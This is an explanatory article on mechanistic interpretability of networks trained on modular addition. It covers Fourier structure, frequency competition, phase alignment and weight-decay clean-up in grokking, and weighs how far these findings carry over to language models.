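# Which properties of toy algorithmic tasks make their learned mechanisms unrepresentative

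## Toy algorithmic tasks and how they differ from natural ones

A toy algorithmic task is a small synthetic task with an exact rule that researchers use to study how neural networks learn. The best-known example is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers x and y and must predict (x + y) mod p, the remainder after dividing their sum by p. The networks that learn it are tiny by current standards, and their solution is so regular that researchers can write much of it as a formula, which nobody can do for a large language model.

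*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for studying such networks, which is that a controlled setting can bring out basic mechanisms that may apply more broadly. They may not, because modular addition is an unusual task to train a network on, and some of what people have found could be a result of that.

### The standard experiment

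*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets the modulus p to 113. Both x and y run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. One rule determines every answer, as in an example from *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a tutorial that retraces the experiment: 70 + 50 = 120, and 120 mod 113 = 7. Nanda and colleagues used a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a single layer and 512 hidden neurons. They trained it on a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that started this line of work, compares the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

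Each number enters the network as a one-hot token. The number 70 becomes a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the position for 70 and a 0 everywhere else. Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so the input doesn't mark 70 as closer to 71 than to 12, and the network can learn numerical order only from the answers. Power and colleagues point out that, for a prime p and excluding zero, multiplication modulo p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, so a network cannot distinguish the two.

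Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training pairs. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to each of the 113 possible answers, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the training pairs. Spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. Complete certainty in the right answers would give a loss of 0, but finite weights can't produce it, so a network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

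Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step, and in Nanda and colleagues' setup it shrinks them by a thousandth. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss therefore halves about every 700 steps of their 40,000-step run.

Grokking is generalisation that occurs long after the network has fitted its training data. In the p = 113 experiment, the network memorises the training pairs within roughly 1,400 passes through the data, while its accuracy on held-out pairs stays low. That accuracy climbs to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. Power and colleagues, who named the effect, report a more extreme case in division modulo 97, where training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps but held-out accuracy took close to a million to reach that level. They add that such effects are much more pronounced on these datasets than on natural data.

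Weight decay often speeds up grokking a great deal, and some set-ups seem to depend on it, but it is not always necessary. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with some form of regularisation, meaning weight decay or another method that discourages complicated solutions. But Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network that grokked with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and the million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay either.

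### Weights as sums of waves

In the simplest networks for this task, each hidden neuron has p weights for each input, one per symbol. Because the inputs are one-hot coded, feeding in the number 70 picks out the weight for 70. The neuron also has p output weights, one for each possible answer. Plotting each set of weights against the symbols 0, 1, 2 and so on shows its shape.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of p numbers as a constant plus a sum of cosine waves. Each wave has a frequency (how many cycles it completes over the p symbols), a magnitude (its height) and a phase (its horizontal shift, written as an angle). For p = 5 there are two waves:

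w(j) = a₀ + a₁ cos(72°·j + φ₁) + a₂ cos(144°·j + φ₂), for j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

Here 72° is a fifth of a full turn. For p = 5, frequencies 3 and 4 add nothing new because their waves take the same values at whole-number positions as waves of frequency 2 and 1. An odd p has (p − 1)/2 separate frequencies, so p = 113 has 56.

Suppose a neuron's five weights are 1, 2, 0, −1 and −2. They average to zero, so a₀ = 0. To find the frequency-1 wave, multiply each weight by cos(72°·j), add up the results and scale by 2/5, which gives 0.72. The same steps with sines give 1.76. The magnitude is then √(0.72² + 1.76²) = 1.90, and the phase comes out at −67.6°, which puts the crest of the wave almost exactly over symbol 1. Frequency 2 has magnitude 0.62 and phase −63.7°. The two waves add back up to the original weights:

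| Symbol j | Frequency-1 wave | Frequency-2 wave | Sum (the weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.45 | −0.55 | −2 |

The rewriting turns five numbers into five others (a constant, two magnitudes and two phases), so it loses no information. In this example, frequency 1 holds 90% of the total squared magnitude. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measure a neuron's sparsity by this share for its strongest frequency.

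Any list of numbers, even a random one, can be written as a sum of cosine waves, so finding cosines in a network's weights is not informative by itself. The surprising result is how few frequencies the trained network uses. With p = 113, a random weight vector would be spread over all 56 frequencies, with about 2% on each on average. After training, a typical neuron is a single-frequency neuron, meaning that one frequency dominates its input and output weights, and the network of Nanda and colleagues as a whole makes substantial use of only five.

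Most of the interest in these networks centres on three findings. In frequency competition within a neuron, the weights start as a random mix of all frequencies, and one frequency outgrows the rest. In phase alignment between layers, a neuron's output phase comes to equal the sum of its two input phases, one for x and one for y. Clean-up late in training removes weight components that the generalising solution does not use, namely memorised answers, losing frequencies and idle neurons.

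### Six properties of the task

Modular addition differs from the tasks that people train large networks for in at least six ways. Next-word prediction, the basic training task of language models, makes a convenient comparison. (Strictly, these models predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one.)

| Property | Modular addition with p = 113 | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Small, enumerable input space | Only 12,769 inputs exist, and the training set can hold a large share of them. | Nobody can list the possible passages. Almost any long passage is new to the model. |
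| One-hot tokens | Each number is a single symbol, equally far from all the others. | Tokens are discrete symbols too, but one word or number may span several of them. |
| Exact symmetry | Raising x by 1 moves the answer on by 1, for every pair without exception. | Regularities such as the even spacing of the months hold on average. |
| A single skill, with capacity to spare | One rule covers everything, and the network has more neurons than the rule requires. | Grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else have to share the same weights. |
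| Uniform sampling, no long tail | All numbers and all answers turn up about equally often. | A few words and patterns are everywhere, and a great many are rare. |
| Deterministic labels | Each pair has one right answer, and the training data always gives it. | Several continuations are usually plausible, and the text contains one of them. |

Natural language has far more possible inputs than a toy task. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses one model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and another trained on up to 9 trillion tokens of text. That vocabulary allows about a million billion different three-token strings, around a hundred times the number of tokens in the training text. Most of those strings are gibberish, but real passages run to thousands of tokens. Coverage, the share of all possible inputs that appears in the training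 set, is 30% in the standard toy experiment and practically zero for language. The toy task's small input space also allows a more complete test. Nanda and colleagues could check every pair that the network had not trained on, so saying that it generalises is a claim about all possible inputs.

Sampling differs nearly as much. The toy task uses 113 numbers about equally often, so the ten most common account for roughly 9% of the inputs. In a standard extract of Wikipedia, the ten most common words make up over 20% of all occurrences, according to *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026). Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, and some words occur only once in a dataset. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that the frequencies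 of language models' sub-word tokens move closer to the same law as the vocabulary grows.

Skills, like words, probably have a long tail. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) treats language modelling as a large collection of separate skills whose frequencies of use follow a power law, so a model learns the common ones first and always has rarer ones left to learn. This is a hypothesis. The paper calls its own measurement on natural text quite imprecise, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still introduces the idea as an assumption. If it is roughly right, a language model always has another use for a free neuron, whereas a network for modular addition runs out of new features to learn. When Gromov made his network wider than the number of frequencies, it gained only more copies of the same waves at different phases. These extra neurons are an example of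 capacity slack, which means neurons or dimensions beyond what the task needs.

Other contrasts in the table are weaker than they look. The one-hot row is the weakest, since a language model also starts with discrete tokens and turns them into vectors. But the toy task lacks everything else that could distinguish one token from another, such as spelling, differences in frequency and thousands of varied contexts.

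Language also has some symmetry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) shows that how often two months occur near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. This is an example of translation symmetry, in which a statistic of two items depends only on the distance between them. The symmetry in text is approximate and describes averages over a small group of words, whereas in modular addition it is exact and covers the whole task.

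Label uncertainty is also a matter of degree. The network of Nanda and colleagues reaches a test loss of about 0.0000002, which is possible only because each question has a single answer. For text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates that even an ideal model would be left with about 0.59 bits per byte under its test conditions, against 0.64 for the best existing model it measured. At nearly five characters per token, 0.59 bits per byte is close to three bits per token, or the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely options. But this estimate is an extrapolation based on contexts of only 512 bytes. Scheibner and colleagues find that uncertainty keeps falling as contexts grow to about 10,000 characters, with a growing share of tokens becoming almost perfectly predictable.

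### What "unrepresentative" means

A finding about modular addition is unrepresentative if it does not appear in networks trained on natural data, or if it appears there from a different cause. Because modular addition has all six properties, directly comparing a network trained on it with a language model cannot show which property is responsible for a difference.

The delay in grokking can disappear when training data is plentiful. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once, yet it still learned the same wave-based solution as before. They also tried ordinary addition of five-digit numbers, drawing fresh pairs at every step from about ten billion, and saw a delay only when they cut the training set to 700 examples. Scarce data is therefore necessary for the delay but not for the solution, so a single verdict on "the toy results" would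 be wrong about one of them. The delay also occurs outside algorithmic data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

Differences between toy and natural tasks are harder to spot when different causes produce similar representations. Language models place the twelve months on a circle, much as a network trained on modular addition places its numbers. Karkada and colleagues get such circles from simple word-embedding models, which learn only from counts of which words occur near each other and never have to add anything. On that account, the circle of months does not come from calendar arithmetic. It is debatable how different the two causes are, though, because Wang and colleagues derive the waves in the toy network from a shift symmetry in its training data too.

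## How frequencies compete, phases align and unused components disappear

All three findings appear in one small experiment by He and colleagues. They set p to 23, which gives 11 separate frequencies, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. For most measurements they trained on all 529 pairs, because this makes training steadier and the weights easier to interpret. They held out pairs only to study grokking.

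### The network and its learned weights

Given x and y, the network computes a score (a logit) for every possible answer j:

score(j) = Σₘ ξₘ[j] · σ(θₘ[x] + θₘ[y])

The sum runs over the 512 neurons. Neuron m, with input weights θₘ and output weights ξₘ, adds its input weights for x and y, applies an activation function σ, and multiplies the result by its output weight for answer j. For σ, most of the experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while the proofs use squaring because it is easier to analyse. A softmax then turns the 23 scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

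The weights start out random. By the end of training, a cosine wave fits each neuron's weights almost perfectly:

θₘ[j] = α cos(ωj + φ)

ξₘ[j] = β cos(ωj + ψ)

Here ω = 360° × k/23, where k is the neuron's one dominant frequency, which is the same in both layers. The magnitudes α and β end up similar across neurons. Among neurons with the same frequency, the input phases φ are spread roughly evenly around the circle, but each neuron's output phase ψ is twice its input phase (ψ = 2φ).

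Phase alignment produces this doubled phase when x and y share the same input weights, because each input contributes a phase of φ and the two add up to 2φ. A follow-up paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives x and y separate weights. The two input phases can then differ, and the output phase converges to their sum.

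### How the neurons' votes add up

Squaring is useful here because the square of cos A + cos B contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). If A depends on x and B depends on y, the cos(A + B) term depends on x + y, which the network has to find. Adding the two waves without squaring the sum would not produce this term.

With squaring as the activation and aligned phases, one neuron adds to the score of answer j an amount equal to α²β times

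cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The first cosine in the square brackets is the useful one because it peaks when j is the right answer. It contains no φ because the output phase of 2φ cancels the 2φ that squaring produces. If the output phase were off by 30°, this wave would shift by 30° and peak at wrong answers. The other two cosines do depend on φ, so their peaks fall in different places for neurons with different phases. When the phases are spread evenly around the circle, these terms cancel in the sum over neurons. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting, in which each neuron's vote is biased but the biases average out.

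The factor in front of the brackets remains a problem because it makes the strength of a neuron's contribution depend on the gap between x and y, and adding phases doesn't remove that dependence. The factor, cos²(ω(x − y)/2), equals ½ + ½ cos(ω(x − y)). Multiplied by the useful cosine, the constant term gives a wave that peaks at x + y, and the varying term gives two waves half as high, one peaking at 2x and the other at 2y.

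Adding up all 11 frequencies sharpens the peaks. At a peak every cosine equals 1 and they sum to 11, while everywhere else they sum to −½. For x = 3 and y = 9, the scores are as follows, in units of α²β times the number of neurons per frequency:

| Answer j | Score |
|---|---|
| 12, the right answer (x + y) | 5.25 |
| 6 and 18, the false peaks (2x and 2y) | 2.375 each |
| Each of the other 20 answers | −0.5 |

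The true peak is p/8, or 2.875, higher than the two false peaks. With large enough weights, the softmax turns this lead into near-certainty. The right answer gets a probability of about 85% if one unit in the table equals a logit difference of 1, and 99.998% if it equals a difference of 4. When x equals y, both false peaks fall on the right answer and raise its logit.

A calculation based on squaring can also apply to the network in the experiment, which used ReLU. ReLU(s) is the sum of s/2 and |s|/2, and the s/2 parts cancel across evenly spread phases. The remaining |s| part, like squaring, treats positive and negative inputs alike. He and colleagues checked this by replacing the activation function after training. With the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential, the network still got every answer right. With s or s³, it scored about 4%, the level of random guessing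 among 23 answers.

They also built 128-neuron networks by hand, with weights of a fixed size, to test how much the spread of frequencies and phases matters. With all 11 frequencies, the loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. With four it averaged 0.029, and with one it was 1.64. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle gave a loss of 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 (ln 23) from assigning equal probability to all 23 answers.

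### The race between frequencies within a neuron

He and colleagues studied the early phase of training, when the weights are still tiny, to see how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron's random starting mix. All the scores are then close to zero, so the softmax gives every answer a probability of about 1/23. Gradient descent then simply raises the scores of right answers relative to the average.

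A neuron's output weight for answer j affects the right-answer score for the 23 pairs that sum to j, so its push from gradient descent is the neuron's total activation on those pairs. If the input weights are a wave α cos(ωx + φ) and the activation is squaring, this total is pα² cos(ωj + 2φ) plus a constant. The push on the output weights is therefore a wave of the same frequency, with phase 2φ.

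The output weights already contain a wave of that frequency, with some random phase ψ. Call the difference D = 2φ − ψ the misalignment. The part of the push that lies along the existing wave is proportional to cos D, and it changes the wave's size. The rest is proportional to sin D, and it turns the wave towards phase 2φ. A similar calculation for the input weights gives the full set of equations, with D in radians:

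rate of change of α = 2p · αβ · cos D

rate of change of β = p · α² · cos D

rate of change of D = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

Each frequency in each neuron has its own copy of these equations, and no other frequency appears in them because the task is exactly symmetric. "Competition" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this stage, since one frequency can outgrow the others but doesn't slow their growth.

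Suppose two frequencies in one neuron start at the same size, with α = β, but one is misaligned by 10° and the other by 80°. The first initially grows 5.7 times as fast, because cos 10° is 0.98 and cos 80° is 0.17. The second turns 5.7 times as fast, because sin 80° is 5.7 times sin 10°. The table below shows the solution to the equations, with sizes in multiples of β₀, the starting value of β, and time in units of 1/(pβ₀).

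| Time | Size of the 10° frequency | Its misalignment | Size of the 80° frequency | Its misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10° | 1 | 80° |
| 0.36 | 2 | 0.7° | 1.5 | 10° |
| 0.57 | 10 | under 0.01° | 3.5 | 0.7° |
| 0.62 | 100 | practically 0° | 4.9 | 0.2° |

By the time the first frequency has doubled in size, the second is nearly as well aligned, but the first is already too far ahead in size for the second to catch up. Once a frequency is aligned, its growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so a small lead becomes a huge one. The first frequency takes 0.57 units of time to grow tenfold and less than 0.05 more to grow tenfold again. At the end, it accounts for 99.8% of the two frequencies' combined squared magnitude in the output weights. The second frequency also grows, ending nearly five times as large as it started.

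A frequency that starts with a misalignment above 90° shrinks at first, because the cosine of its misalignment is negative, and grows only once the misalignment has fallen below 90°. One that starts at 100° returns to its original size when its misalignment reaches 80°, and from there it follows the right-hand columns of the table.

He and colleagues found that the winning frequency usually combines a large initial magnitude with a small phase misalignment. They call this a lottery-ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine the outcome. They also prove that when all frequencies start at the same magnitude, the one with the smallest misalignment wins.

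The competition is often closer than in the example. If eleven misalignments are drawn at random between 0° and 180°, the smallest averages 15° and the second-smallest 30°. With those two values, the same equations predict that the runner-up grows to about 35 times its starting size by the time the winner has grown a hundredfold. For the winner to dominate clearly in that case, either the starting weights must be very small, which leaves room for more growth before the equations stop applying, or something later in training must remove the runner-up.

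The follow-up by He and colleagues fixes the length of each neuron's weight vectors, so one frequency can grow only if others shrink. With this constraint, they prove the stronger result that every neuron converges to a single frequency with probability one. The proof still assumes a squaring activation, training on all pairs, and small scores.

With ReLU, neurons separate frequencies slightly less cleanly. When He and colleagues started ReLU neurons with one frequency each, the neurons picked up small amounts of its multiples during training. A neuron that began with only frequency 1 had traces of frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights after 30,000 steps. With squaring, training is unstable because, under the growth law in the table, the few neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned outgrow all the others and dominate the output.

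A ReLU neuron can also fail to settle on a frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied one ReLU neuron trained on every pair without weight decay. Suppose its starting weights make it active for only one pair, and its output weight for that pair's right answer is lower than its other output weights. Its activation then favours wrong answers, so training reduces the activation to zero. A ReLU's gradient is zero when its input is zero or negative, so the weights freeze, with their squared magnitude divided equally among all the frequencies (about 9% each for p = 23). In a second construction, the neuron stays active but memorises only one pair.

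The counterexample shows that training on modular addition does not always produce single-frequency neurons. This probably matters little in practice for wide networks, because a random start with one active pair out of 529 must be very rare, and He and colleagues report the single-frequency pattern in all 512 of their neurons.

### Measuring sparsity and alignment

To follow these changes during training, He and colleagues used two numbers besides loss and accuracy. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how far a neuron's weights concentrate on a few Fourier coefficients. If c₁, c₂, … are the coefficients of its sine and cosine waves, then

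IPR = (c₁⁴ + c₂⁴ + …) / (c₁² + c₂² + …)²

Twenty-three equal coefficients score 1/23, and a single non-zero coefficient scores 1. Normally distributed random weights score 0.12 on average for p = 23. A neuron with only one frequency scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on its phase, because a wave with an arbitrary phase is a mixture of a sine and a cosine. With evenly spread phases, the average is 0.75. The five-weight neuron from the previous section, with 90% of its squared magnitude at one frequency, scores 0.62.

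The alignment measure is the absolute value of sin D at each neuron's dominant frequency, averaged over all neurons. It is 0.64 for random phases and 0 for perfect alignment. It would also be 0 if every phase were off by 180°, but the equations make that position unstable.

### Clean-up

Competition makes the losing frequencies relatively small but doesn't remove them. Weight decay does most of the removal, which is easiest to see when the network trains on only some of the pairs. He et al. trained on a random 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0, and divided the grokking that followed into three stages.

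In the first stage the network memorises. By about step 2,200 it got every training pair right, along with roughly 70% of the held-out pairs. The held-out accuracy came from symmetry, not generalisation. The network uses the same weights for x and y, so it gives (3, 9) and (9, 3) the same output, and learning one is enough to get both right. It failed completely on held-out pairs whose mirror image was also missing from the training set. The network doesn't memorise all training pairs at once, and the order depends on whether the mirror image is present. At this stage most neurons already had a visible dominant frequency and the phases were roughly aligned, but the other frequencies remained as noise that helped to fit the particular training pairs.

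The second stage lasts until about step 10,000. The model already answers every training example correctly, but larger scores would still lower the loss, so the gradient keeps enlarging the weights. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks every component in proportion to its size. Only the dominant frequency gains more from the gradient than it loses to decay. As the others fade, the loss on held-out pairs drops sharply.

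In the third stage, the training loss is close to zero, so the gradient is very small. Weight decay now dominates the updates, the weights shrink overall, and accuracy slowly rises to 100%. This stage is slow because a weight decay of 2.0 removes only 0.02% of a weight per step at the step size of 0.0001 that He and colleagues used. A component that the gradient does not reinforce therefore takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

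The same arithmetic applies to idle neurons. The frozen neuron in Memana's example keeps its weights forever because there is no weight decay. With weight decay, its weights would shrink towards zero because no gradient would oppose the decay.

Clean-up works only if weight decay has a suitable strength. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, covering 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay, with 368 of the 529 pairs for training. In one run with a weight decay of 0.00003, the network memorised the training pairs and never generalised. In another, at 0.00012, it grokked and passed 90% held-out accuracy after 8,300 updates. At 0.0012 it learned the training pairs and then lost them again. The learning rates in these three runs differed too, so weight decay was not the only thing that changed. (The values are not comparable with the 2.0 above,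 because the training method was different.)

### The earlier account from a transformer

The idea of a clean-up phase comes from Nanda and colleagues' study of a transformer for p = 113. The model had five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, just one of these frequencies explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

They tested whether the network depended on these five frequencies by deleting parts of its scores. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was slightly harmful.

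This led to two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, so it measures how well the wave-based solution works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies deleted, so it measures how well the network could do by memorization. Both require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so researchers can calculate them only after training, from saved copies of the weights.

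The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Excluded loss falls along with training loss. Restricted loss stays high, so the key frequencies play little part. |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while training and test loss barely move. The weights shrink. |
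| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply. |

Surprisingly, the wave-based mechanism that will eventually generalise grows throughout the middle phase of training, even though test loss looks flat for thousands of passes. Nanda and colleagues conclude that test accuracy jumps after this mechanism is in place, when weight decay removes the memorised answers.

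In the account for p = 23, weight decay also removes what the general solution does not use, but the timing differs. The transformer's weights shrink from pass 1,400 onwards, while those of the two-layer network keep growing until most of the improvement on held-out pairs is over. The dominant frequencies also appear earlier in the two-layer network, during memorisation. Training on 75% of pairs instead of 30% may explain this, since more data reduces the gain from memorising, but the two networks also differ in architecture and in the size of p.

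*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests the clean-up account more directly by changing the rule that updates the weights. It found that networks trained on modular addition grokked with backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. With several alternatives, networks fitted the training pairs but still had close to zero test accuracy after 15,000 passes. One of these alternatives was feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights.

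A network's weights can change in some directions without affecting its answers on the training data. Weight decay normally shrinks whatever has built up in those directions, but a learning rule that doesn't follow the gradient of the loss can keep adding to it. Across nine set-ups with three runs each, the amount of weight in those directions at the end of training completely separated the runs that grokked from those that didn't.

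That alone is a correlation, but the experiments also included learning rules designed to add a sideways push. The network failed to grok when the push stayed fixed throughout training, but grokked when the push was new each time or faded away. This is good evidence that generalisation depends on both learning the right solution and removing the leftover weight.

### Competition across the network

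Competition between frequencies within a neuron can't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept only five frequencies. According to the follow-up by He and colleagues, random starting weights give every frequency the same chance of winning in any neuron. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency should win in about 47 neurons, and the chance that a particular one wins in none is less than one in a billion billion. This matches the two-layer network, where each neuron has one frequency and the network keeps all 11.

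For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies. If they competed independently within each of 512 neurons, each frequency would end up with about nine neurons, and the probability of any frequency being missing would be around half a percent. The transformer had 512 neurons and was missing 51 frequencies. So frequencies must also compete across neurons in that network, through something the neurons share.

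Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this second kind of competition in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. Their network turns each number into a learned vector of 128 entries, called an embedding, then passes the two vectors through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each frequency in the embedding corresponds to an arrangement of the numbers around a circle. All the frequencies start at similar strengths. After training with strong weight decay, all but three to five of them have shrunk to almost nothing.

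As in the competition within a neuron, frequencies that start stronger are more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues fixed the starting embedding, varied everything else at random, and counted how often each frequency survived. Survival had a correlation of 0.85 with initial strength. When they made a chosen frequency much stronger than the others by hand, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. Early growth was also informative, and a simple classifier that used initial strength and growth over the first few steps predicted which frequencies would survive with 84% accuracy.

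Initial strength doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive. In another test, two frequencies started with a clear lead and the rest started near zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but sometimes one of the near-zero frequencies grew and replaced the second. This would be unlikely in a neuron that followed the equations for p = 23, because a frequency with almost no magnitude barely grows under them.

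The number of frequencies that survive depends on the embedding size and the weight decay. Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survived when they increased the embedding from 16 entries to 128, and fewer survived as they raised the weight decay from low levels. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. But a network can keep every frequency and still get every answer right, as the two-layer network of He and colleagues does, although each of its neurons is sparse in frequency.

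The embedding is a likely reason for the difference. Each neuron in the two-layer network has its own 23 input weights for the one-hot tokens, so it can learn a frequency independently of the others. In the transformer and in Ding and colleagues' network, all neurons share an embedding, so a frequency that disappears from it is lost to all of them. This is an inference from comparing the designs, which also differ in other ways.

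Weight decay also can't reduce the number of frequencies indefinitely, because the network needs several in combination. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network could not do modular addition. With two circles, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

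## Three views of what these findings show

Researchers differ on how much of this applies to other networks. Some think the waves and their phases are specific to modular addition. Others think competition, alignment and clean-up are general features of training that happen to be visible in modular addition. Still others have found waves in models trained on ordinary text, and trace them to symmetry in the data.

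### The details belong to the task

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the p = 113 transformer, calls modular addition "weird". He guesses that none of the Fourier findings will generalise to other problems, but that some of the insights and the general way of thinking will.

Nanda and Lieberum first described the work online in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), and Nanda later added a self-review below the post. In the review, he calls his techniques "super specific" to modular addition and not very useful on real models. This is because the Fourier transform gives researchers a complete list of 56 frequencies to check each neuron against, while a language model has no such list.

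Nanda also thinks that people read too much into grokking. He describes it as fragile, since it requires many passes over the same examples and a small change in the amount of data removes it. With slightly more data the network generalises straight away, and with slightly less it memorises. To produce grokking in five-digit addition, he searched by hand for the amount of data at which the network switches from memorising to generalising. More broadly, he objects that small networks trained on algorithmic problems are poor stand-ins for language models unless they are designed to capture an important property of real models.

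He still values the proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He finds this much more interesting than the algorithm itself or the explanation of grokking.

Even so, his position allows for general mechanisms. Nanda and Lieberum speculated that each circuit (a group of components that together perform one operation) forms in a phase change, with a sudden drop in loss, and that a large model's smooth loss curve is the sum of many such small drops. They also saw sudden drops in several other toy tasks. In the self-review, Nanda still treats this idea as a hint that needs much more evidence from real models.

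He also hoped that the Fourier results would be relevant to how language models add, and to some extent they are. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), pretrained language models represent number tokens with Fourier components. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether Fourier structure appears depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If each token holds three digits, for example, the last token of 1567 + 2890 = 4457 is 457, which is 567 + 890 modulo 1000. Ordinary addition then includes modular addition, and the model learns circular representations. This is compatible with Nanda's doubts, because the Fourier structure still appears where the task makes it useful.

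### Training mechanisms that could be general

The case for generality is based on how the waves form. He and colleagues report the same findings for other choices of p, if the network is wide enough and training goes well. They summarise their growth equations as a loop in which better alignment makes the magnitudes grow faster and larger magnitudes speed up alignment.

That loop arises because the output weights multiply what the input weights produce. Each layer's gradient therefore depends on the other layer's weights, and a pattern that is strong and well matched in both layers outgrows the rest. None of this depends on the task being arithmetic. Most neural networks stack layers in this way, and any classifier can meet the starting condition of scores close to zero. On this reasoning, other networks should have similar races between the patterns in their data.

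He et al. are more cautious, saying only that such mechanisms may apply more broadly. They also point out that theories of feature learning tend to assume a well-structured target and clearly defined features, so how features are learned from natural data remains largely unclear.

One of their observations, about memorisation, may be the most likely to apply elsewhere. In their grokking run, the network first learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set. By step 1,000, when it had learned these, its accuracy on the other training pairs had fallen to zero, and it learned those later. A mirrored pair in effect appears twice as often in training. He and colleagues call this pattern common-to-rare. If a twofold difference in frequency is enough to produce it, the much larger differences between common and rare words could have a strong effect.

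Another argument for generality compares networks trained on related tasks. The universality hypothesis holds that such networks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) write in *A Toy Model of Universality* that lessons from small models will transfer to the large ones people use if the hypothesis is true, but that if it is false, researchers should concentrate on automated tools that can interpret large models directly.

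They tested the hypothesis on seven groups. A group is, roughly, a set of operations in which any two combine into another and each has an inverse that undoes it. Examples include addition modulo 113 and the rearrangements of five objects. All their networks appeared to use one family of algorithms, built from irreducible representations, which are the smallest building blocks for writing a group's elements as matrices. For modular addition, these blocks are the Fourier modes. But the blocks a network used, their number and the order in which it learned them varied with the random start.

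Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports weak universality, meaning that models share principles, and counts against strong universality, meaning that every model learns the same features. They still see promise in a "periodic table" of features that networks draw from. They also found phases of memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up in the network that learned rearrangements, so clean-up is not limited to modular addition.

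Even the weak version is disputed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note that Stander and colleagues found a different algorithm in networks trained on permutations under identical conditions. McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract algorithm that covers both, called the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

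The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a coset, which here is a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer belongs to both cosets. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but neurons can do something similar with waves. A single-frequency neuron responds to numbers near the crests of its wave, which gives a rough set of candidates, and neurons with other frequencies narrow that set further.

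This takes surprisingly few frequencies. Suppose a network adds up m equally strong waves with randomly chosen frequencies, all peaking at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer then beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a 10% lead. For a modulus of a million, twelve are enough. The five frequencies in Nanda's transformer are therefore about as many as it needs.

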